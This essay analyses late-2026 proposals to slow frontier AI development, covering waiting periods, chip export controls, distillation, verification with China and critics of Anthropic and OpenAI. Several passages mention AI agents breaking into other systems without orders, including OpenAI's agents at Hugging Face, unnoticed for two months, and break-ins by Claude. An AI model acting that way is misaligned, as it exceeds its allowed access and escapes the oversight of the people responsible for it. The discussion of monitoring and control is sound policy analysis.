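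It also matters whether a rule delays a model's release or only its use in research. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back releases for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Amodei's waiting period lets the developer sell the new model immediately, so a Chinese company could buy access through a proxy and use the model in its own research while the developer was still waiting. Delaying the release too would protect the lead better, but the public would lose the early access that the AI Futures Project counts as a benefit of its proposed lag.

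None of this gives Amodei the extra year or two he wants for alignment work, since he puts the American lead at 12 months at most. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that competition with China is not so strong an objection to a pause.

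### Keeping the lead long enough to spend it

Amodei proposes lengthening the lead over China and using part of it for safety. He wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to prevent smuggling. They would also cut off remote access to data centres, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limit distillation. Infocom reports that in November he asked Congress to add the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill.

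Chips are the most promising target because China struggles to make its own. The Decoder cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic uses the same analysis to argue for the controls. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

The controls still leave China with wide access to American chips, though. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of next year. Chinese companies buy some of them legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have relabelled others with an invented brand. The largest channel is renting, which American rules allow, of chips in foreign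 data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Enforcement can work. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Stricter controls could also provoke retaliation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China can restrict rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

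Distillation is harder to stop because a developer has to let customers see its model's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspicious requests, and Anthropic's early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But Chinese resellers still offer access through overseas accounts. ChinaTalk notes that hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills. When a model edits files and runs programs on a customer's machine, the customer sees each step and can train another model on the steps that produced working code. Coding is the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

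Theft of the weights would be worse than either leak, because a spy who copied an unreleased model could erase the lead in a day. Anthropic is using part of its six-week delay to strengthen security for the next model's weights. If that prevents one theft, the delay will have preserved more of the lead than the six weeks it gave up.

The strategy's weakness is its timing. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects the controls to widen the lead over the next three to five years. He also thinks models may soon be able to build their successors. Keeping chips out of China in 2029 won't give developers more time for safety work in 2027. Closing the rental market and protecting weights could help much sooner, because they affect computing power and models that already exist.

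### The Chinese response and the incident hotline

China's government read Amodei's September essay mainly as a plan to hold China back. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quoted the newspaper as saying the proposal would uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in frontier technology and shut China out of global AI governance. The Commerce Ministry said American complaints about distillation were groundless, because many AI companies do it.

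The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead and wants to deny China the chips it would need to catch up. But he also asks American companies to give up part of their lead, which a plan purely for dominance wouldn't require.

Chinese officials also worry about AI. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" can now use it to find weaknesses at scale and carry out complex hacks. He treated this as a foreign threat to China, whereas Amodei worries about systems that nobody controls.

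Some Chinese researchers dislike the race but distrust the American companies even more. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of the developer DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his work within a year. Liu wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the models anyway, which is the same collective action problem that American developers describe. His remedy is to supply frontier AI to everyone openly and cheaply, which he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do.

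Xi has called for a framework for global AI governance among developing countries and has promoted China as a leader in open-source AI. He said at the White House in September that AI development should always stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Altman and Brockman could agree with that principle, but it sets no capability ceiling or waiting period.

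The summit did produce one practical step, an agreement between the two governments to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which use nearly the same wording. The channel could be valuable if a group of American AI agents broke into Chinese systems without anyone's orders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Chinese officials might otherwise take the break-in for a deliberate attack. However, the channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

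Trump has ruled out going much further. The day after Xi's visit ended, he said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." By early October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### What could inspectors verify across borders?

Amodei says an agreement with China would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. A ban on AI help with biological weapons might meet the second condition, since a government that broke it would risk an epidemic at home. A limit on the pace of development needs verification, and some parts of the limit are much easier to check than others.

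| What an agreement might limit | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Buildings, power supply and cooling, partly by satellite | What the chips inside are doing |
| Chips | Factory output, sales and export records | Smuggled and rented chips |
| Declared training runs | Whether the records match the chips and electricity used | Undeclared runs elsewhere |
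| A finished model's capability | Results of joint tests | A stronger model that the developer keeps secret |
| Use of new models in AI research | Very little without inspectors inside the company | Nearly everything |

A developer could get around a limit on training runs by renting computing power abroad. 80,000 Hours reports that in early 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, and planned to fly home with the finished model.

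Suppose each server held eight chips and each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for the Nvidia chips of that period. The 2,400 chips would complete 10²⁵ operations in about 120 days but need more than three years for 10²⁶. Inspectors could therefore police a limit of 10²⁶ fairly well, because a developer would need a much larger cluster to break it quickly. But that limit would miss many frontier models, including most of Anthropic's 2026 releases by Sam McCandlish's account. A limit of 10²⁵ would cover more of them, but a developer could break it with a few hundred servers in another country.

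A waiting period would be harder still to verify. Inspectors would have to see which model performed which research task, and embedded evaluators are only starting to do this at one American company. Anthropic and OpenAI already worry that evaluators could carry secrets from one company to the other. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its AI companies.

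In the two-company example, cooperation required a good chance of catching a cheater, and that chance had to be higher the more the cheater stood to gain. Between states, the gain could be military, and the chance of detection is lower. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the government speed up work on verification technology for parties that don't trust each other. This work is worth doing even for people who oppose a slowdown, because it will take time and neither country has to accept limits first.

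### Open-weight models and developers below the frontier

A developer that sells access to a model can withdraw that access, as the US government forced Anthropic to do in June. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and train it further, and no authority can recall it.

This limits what a capability ceiling can achieve. Suppose the leading American companies stop at some level for a year while everyone else continues. At the recent average lag, an open-weight model would reach the same level after four months. For the other eight months, anybody could modify it and try to go further while the companies with the most safety staff remained paused. mtslive argues in *America First* that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too, since they depend partly on American advances. If so, the open model would take longer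 than four months to arrive, but nobody could recall it after its release.

A government can regulate use at home more easily than development abroad. The EU's rules already apply to Chinese models that companies put on the European market, and Washington could bar American businesses from using models that hadn't undergone its tests. Such a ban would be costly. Kumari cites figures showing that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year. Some of them can handle about three-quarters of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform at a fifth of the cost of American models. A ban also wouldn't stop criminals from downloading the same models.

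Developers just below the frontier pose a similar problem inside the United States. California's revenue threshold spares small companies most compliance costs, but the ability to build a dangerous model doesn't depend on revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but trail them by months. A ceiling would therefore have to apply to any developer approaching the limit, whatever its size, and cover publishing weights as well as training.

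### Do export controls make an agreement harder?

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts its access to chips. In comments reported by NDTV, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai said China would like the United States to remove "containment measures" such as export controls, and that the two sides need mutual trust before they can discuss sensitive technical matters. Amodei proposes keeping the controls in place while seeking cooperation.

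A large American lead could itself be dangerous, even if Washington sees it as a safety margin. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that talk of a race may misrepresent China's priorities, and that American technology companies have used it since 2018 to argue against regulation.

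Fist and colleagues reply that a longer lead gives the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. Without controls, American companies would also have less of a lead to use for safety work if the talks failed. The September summit gives this view some support, because China agreed to the incident channel while the controls were in force. But the channel required almost no concessions from China. Allowing foreign inspections of its data centres would be a major concession, and Beijing has little reason to make it if China would still be kept permanently behind.

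Washington can use its chip controls as leverage only if it is willing to relax them. It could offer to relax some in return for inspections, and restore them if China cheated. Chips already delivered would stay in China, so the first shipments would have to be small. Amodei doesn't want export controls loosened. Trump has approved the sale of some advanced chips but doesn't want limits on AI in return.

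## Do the remedies match the danger the companies describe?

Competition with China gives American companies a reason not to stop developing frontier AI, but it doesn't explain why they have asked so little of themselves at home. Critics of several kinds have criticized this.

Critics say the heads of the leading companies warn of catastrophe within a year or two but offer measures that are small, voluntary or undefined. The botnet Amodei warns of could arrive by September 2027, and Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as that year. Yet Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and OpenAI has proposed limits without specifying them. The critics argue that people who believed such warnings would do much more.

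In September, Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days later. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the essay repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point and differed only on the remedy. Anthropic offered to let outsiders observe it, but any slowdown depended on others. Since then, the only changes to that position have been a six-week delay and a 14-day wait.

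How badly the remedies fall short depends on which danger they are meant to prevent. A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be terrible, but people would recover from it. Amodei also thinks the risks depend heavily on how carefully companies work, and that the right choices can make them "very small". Favouring a moderate slowdown is consistent with that belief. That position is much harder to defend for anyone who agrees with the Anthropic safety leader who, Infobae reports, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%.

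### The proposals side by side

In this table, the trigger is whatever starts a duty, and the measure is how anyone would tell whether a company had met it.

| Proposal | Trigger | Measure | Who verifies | Consequence of a breach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | None, since access is continuous | No common standard for access or reporting | The evaluators | Bad publicity | Six METR staff at Anthropic; OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors |
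| OpenAI's capability ceilings | A capability threshold, with no level named | Perplexity and other tests, with monitorability as the first condition | Not named | Not named | Proposal |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Days, and whether work counts as capability research | Nobody named | None | Trial at one company |
| The Accord | None, since controls apply throughout training and use | Each company's own standards | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | None | Signed by six companies; the text sets no deadlines, but at a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month |
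| Amodei's five principles | Training, internal use or release; a large gain in capability; capability thresholds | 60 to 90 days for the wait, otherwise left to lawmakers | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Officials could block training or use | Outline, with no bill |

As critics complain, every measure the companies have started is voluntary. Only Amodei's principles include a real sanction, but they are an outline for a law. Officials would need clear procedures for blocking a model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), but nobody has written them.

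OpenAI's ceilings are the least defined. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair description of what binds the company today. OpenAI has at least promised to keep publishing its progress on perplexity, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, so outsiders could see how fast it was approaching a limit if the industry set one.

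"Small" describes the 14-day wait but not the fifth principle. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes that principle as a power to block the training of models that pass a threshold without corresponding safeguards. A regulator could use this power to stop training at every American frontier developer. In the table, measures that would slow a company down more are further from being in force.

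### Is the slowdown too small?

The mathematician Olle Häggström estimates how much delay the 14-day wait would add in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. If all progress ceased during each wait, the waits would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90. He wants Amodei to stop the car, and he now thinks 85 km/h would have been a better figure for the plan than 50.

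The same calculation is much more favorable to the wait that Amodei wants in law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two he hopes to spend on alignment. But progress would continue during the waits, because people and older models would keep working. The AI Futures Project estimated that a compulsory wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Häggström is therefore right about the trial, and the legal version would probably fall well short of Amodei's aim.

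Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". He is right about the waiting period, since research cycles can keep getting shorter while the wait stays the same length. But a power to block training could stop the acceleration if officials were willing to use it.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He supports a position called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and the technologist Vitalik Buterin have defended it in replies.

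A stop by one developer might not gain much time by itself. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped, a rival could reach the same point a few months later, which is about as long as the 84 days Häggström finds derisory. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and its employee Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, Freedom Bunker reports.

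Much therefore depends on the second half of SURA, raising awareness. If a company worth more than a trillion dollars closed its frontier research because the work was too dangerous, governments would find it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing. It is unclear whether they would act on it. Häggström's moral argument holds either way, because a person can refuse to take part in something that others will do anyway.

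Supporters of the ban on superintelligence want Congress to stop companies from developing it. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," wrote Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the ban.

The best defence of partial measures is that they create the means of checking stricter ones. The New Indian Express cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. The newspaper uses the example against Amodei's speed limit, because a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. But the example also supports starting with embedded evaluators, who can observe activity that satellites can't detect. Without them, a company could secretly break a ban on training.

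In the test-ban example, however, the treaty that also prohibited underground tests came 33 years later, and Amodei's forecast leaves less than one year. By September 2027 there will probably be evaluators at a few companies and some completed audits under the Accord, but a federal law with the power to block training is much less likely. The step-by-step approach is sensible if the danger is five years off, but it fits badly with the dates Amodei has given.

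### How would Amodei know when to stop?

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds, in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he expects to learn in time if he is wrong.

The promise has no trigger, measure or verifier, so most of its row in the table would be blank. It is also weaker than the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. That commitment set a condition outsiders could at least argue about, whereas only Amodei can report a change in his beliefs. According to Infobae, he has also admitted that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

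Mowshowitz calls Amodei's outlook an "operational excellence" theory, in which competent, careful people can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts this will remain true of systems far more capable than people. The dispute is about whether companies will still be able to see and fix problems as systems become more capable. The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. Outsiders could study it afterwards in great detail, but OpenAI had missed its agents' break-ins for two months.

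Amodei's September essay begins to outline a better promise. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he favoured checkpoints at which a model that had reached a set level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties to advance. He also named four uses for the extra time: fixing weak monitoring and isolation of models, alignment research, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and better tests. Without a law or a rival's consent, Anthropic could turn the checkpoints into a stopping rule by publishing, in advance, a test result that would make it halt, and by letting METR announce when that result occurred.

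Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that everybody joined. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Only the first would disappear if China took part. If that reason is decisive, the most valuable thing Amodei could do is help bring about an agreement with China. If the other two are enough, he would keep developing AI even with a perfect agreement, and China is not really the obstacle. Mowshowitz suspects the second is Amodei's view and wants him to say so. In *AI #195*, he advises settling whether a pause would ideally be good before asking how to bring it about.

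Amodei's statements support both readings. The New Indian Express says he describes four levels of possible agreement with China, the highest being a full pause. But Amodei also thinks delay would harm people. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a year's delay leads to 5 million deaths that new treatments would have prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Cutting a 10% risk to 9% would save 80 million lives on average. So the medical benefits alone are a weak argument against a pause for anyone who puts the risk that high, provided the pause reduces it. If researchers learned nothing during the year, the delay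 would cause the 5 million deaths without making AI safer. Amodei's position therefore rests mainly on his belief that companies can make the risk very small without stopping, which Mowshowitz wants him to justify.

Mowshowitz made a milder version of this complaint in January. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of an earlier Amodei essay, he summarized the essay as warning that AI might kill everyone while also warning against calling for anything that required too great a sacrifice. Amodei, who proposed no slowdown then, has since proposed a voluntary one and later a law that could block training. His proposals still fall short of the danger he describes, but they are getting closer to matching it, which is hard to explain as pure cynicism.

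### Racing while warning

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and that such AI could put great power in a few hands, while the company "races to build it first". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

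Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed the statement against Anthropic, including Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of speeding up AI. People who want opposite things from the industry can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words, but they could hardly agree on what it should do instead. Exame also points out that the statement is an accusation, not a technical test of Anthropic's models.

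The best evidence for the charge came from Anthropic's stock listing. The company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the largest listing in history, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Its filing with the securities regulator described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next, Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports. Amodei wants to put a speed limit on this same process. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about extinction in public while boasting to investors about their "competitive advantage".

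The two messages are consistent, because using AI to build AI can be dangerous for everyone and profitable for whoever does it first. That combination is why the industry has a collective action problem. But shareholders have now invested in the expectation of that profit. A 14-day wait barely affects the virtuous cycle, while a regulator with the power to extend the wait would affect it substantially.

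Anthropic has some protection against its new owners. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public mission, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board even after the listing, Exame reports. These arrangements allow the company to put safety before profit but don't require it to. Nobody has yet seen the trust overrule shareholders on a decision worth tens of billions of dollars.

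Dave Karpf concludes more broadly that the people who profit from AI should not decide how fast it develops. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects the company to revise any of its proposals that gets in its way.

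Delaying the listing would have been a way to pace development, because the money raised can buy computing power. It would also have been an expensive sacrifice that rivals were not making. The record better supports Karpf's prediction about revised proposals. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment when the commitment became inconvenient, and its October draft bill was far weaker than the principles Amodei published a month later.

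Amodei has answered a similar attack at length. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* contrasts Amodei's list of costly decisions with a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei cites the delay to Mythos, strict filters against biological misuse, a clash with the US defence department, the refusal to sell to companies based in China and a recent gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin cites deals for $500 billion of computing, a team designing Anthropic's own chips and the weakened safety policy. He also cites a letter in which the company told Congress that break-ins by Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later withdrew.

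Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list were substantially costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Early commitments that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than essays are, but they are weak evidence that the measures are sufficient, because a company can give up a lot of revenue and still move too fast.

One item on Calvin's list is harder to answer. He says that after the Accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Yet Amodei writes in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up first place and keep part of its influence over other companies' safeguards, though it would lose sales and perhaps access to the best models for safety research.

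The conflict of interest also affects people who might criticise Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety says that the company's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are roughly its sole funders, and that researchers therefore hesitate to speak up for fear of losing grants or jobs. This overstates the leaders' share of the funding, since Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funds such work. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and at the listing price, every 1% of the company they own would mean $12 billion in donations. Critics and evaluators who depend on such donations will find it harder to be independent, even if nobody threatens them.

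### Does the alarm serve the companies?

Other critics dispute the companies' account of the danger. President Trump doubts that any business would ask for rules that could ruin it, The New Indian Express reports. Critics usually explain such requests as regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, the video-company founder who worries about the regulator's power, says that rules written for developers with many lawyers let those developers shut out newcomers. The French developer Mistral objected in July to a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

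Some rows of the table fit this theory much better than others. The Accord fits it well because, as AI Central argues, the signatories would have written the rules for their smaller competitors if Congress turned the text into law. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier has the opposite effect, because it applies only to the leading companies. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by tying the expensive duties to a model's capability, which would exempt small companies doing harmless work.

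Capture also explains why companies might want a danger to exist, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Outside investigators confirmed that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the warnings helped the companies present themselves as cautious leaders just before the midterm elections, when they also needed fresh capital. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years. Alberto argues similarly in his newsletter that Amodei wanted safety rules long before he had the power to shape them, and adds that having investors to satisfy doesn't make a person dishonest.

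Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the news agency that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as militaries using AI systems to kill people. Better monitoring might catch more of the hacking incidents she has in mind, but none of the five proposals deals with military use or mass surveillance.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts more of the companies' case than most sceptics do. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he calls the thesis that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" but agrees that companies are proceeding without adequate care. He thinks sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and a kind of elitism. He explains this by arguing that evolution gave people both selfish and group-minded drives, which conflict in large modern societies. People,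 including himself, he says, cope with the conflict by telling themselves flattering stories about their own motives.

Nobody can test a theory like that on one chief executive, and it applies equally well to Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build general AI. But it suggests that people will sincerely promise whatever requires the least sacrifice from them, and the table roughly fits that pattern. The delayed pretraining run and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra are exceptions, but it would take more and longer exceptions to break the pattern.

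### Slowing down to go faster

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) defends pacing from the perspective of people who want rapid progress, adapting a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A company that rushes may lose more time to accidents than it gains. The government took Anthropic's most advanced models out of use for nearly three weeks in June, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security.

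Whether pacing speeds up progress in the long run depends on how likely a serious setback is and how much pacing reduces that risk. Suppose pacing slows progress by 10%, or 1.2 months a year, and a disaster would lead governments to shut down frontier research for two years. If pacing cut the yearly chance of such a disaster from 10% to 4%, it would save an average of 6% × 24 = 1.44 months a year, and the industry would come out slightly ahead. If it cut the chance only to 6%, it would save 0.96 months a year, and the industry would end up slightly behind. These numbers are invented, but they show why an accelerationist might support better monitoring and still oppose a capability ceiling, which could hold progress back for years. The argument makes it easier to win support for modest measures, but not from people who think those measures are themselves the problem.

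### What the critics would put in the table

Few of the critics offer a complete alternative. A company that stopped unilaterally would need no verifier, but every other developer would remain free to continue. The MisAnthropic Statement asks people to reject Anthropic's conduct but proposes no rule to govern it. The proposed ban on superintelligence would have the force of law, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covers.

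Karpf comes closer to matching the danger. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that companies would slow themselves down if the government held them liable for their products' hacking and enforced the rules strictly. His proposal has a trigger, a verifier and a penalty, and some of it needs no new law. He cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much more aggressive. But the penalty would be hard to set. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, so ordinary compensation would barely affect a company worth a trillion dollars. A court or regulator would have to base fines on the damage an attack could have done, which nobody can yet estimate with confidence.

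On 12 November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk of losing control of AI, the Center for AI Safety reports. They say the companies' behaviour is already illegal and quote leading figures from all five acknowledging severe threats. An injunction would bind the companies without action by Congress, but the plaintiffs must first convince a judge that building these systems breaks existing law. The case also makes it harder to see the warnings as mere advertising, because an executive who describes a grave danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about it.

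The companies respond to the charge of vagueness by saying that details have to come from shared standards and law. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's admission that applying them will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Anthropic can point to the Advanced AI Framework it published in June, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as a detailed proposal with third-party audits, disclosure rules and a government power to block models.

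That reply is sound for penalties, which a company can't credibly impose on itself, and for limits that have to be the same for everyone. It doesn't justify the other omissions. OpenAI could name the perplexity at which it would stop and ask for proof of monitorability, even if no rival agreed. Anthropic could ask METR to check the 14 days and publish the result.

Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles, or as much of them as possible, one of his top priorities as chief executive. Charlie Bullock predicts that Anthropic will in practice keep vigorously opposing strong safety laws, though he says he would love to be wrong. Congress does not yet have a bill that would settle whether he is right.
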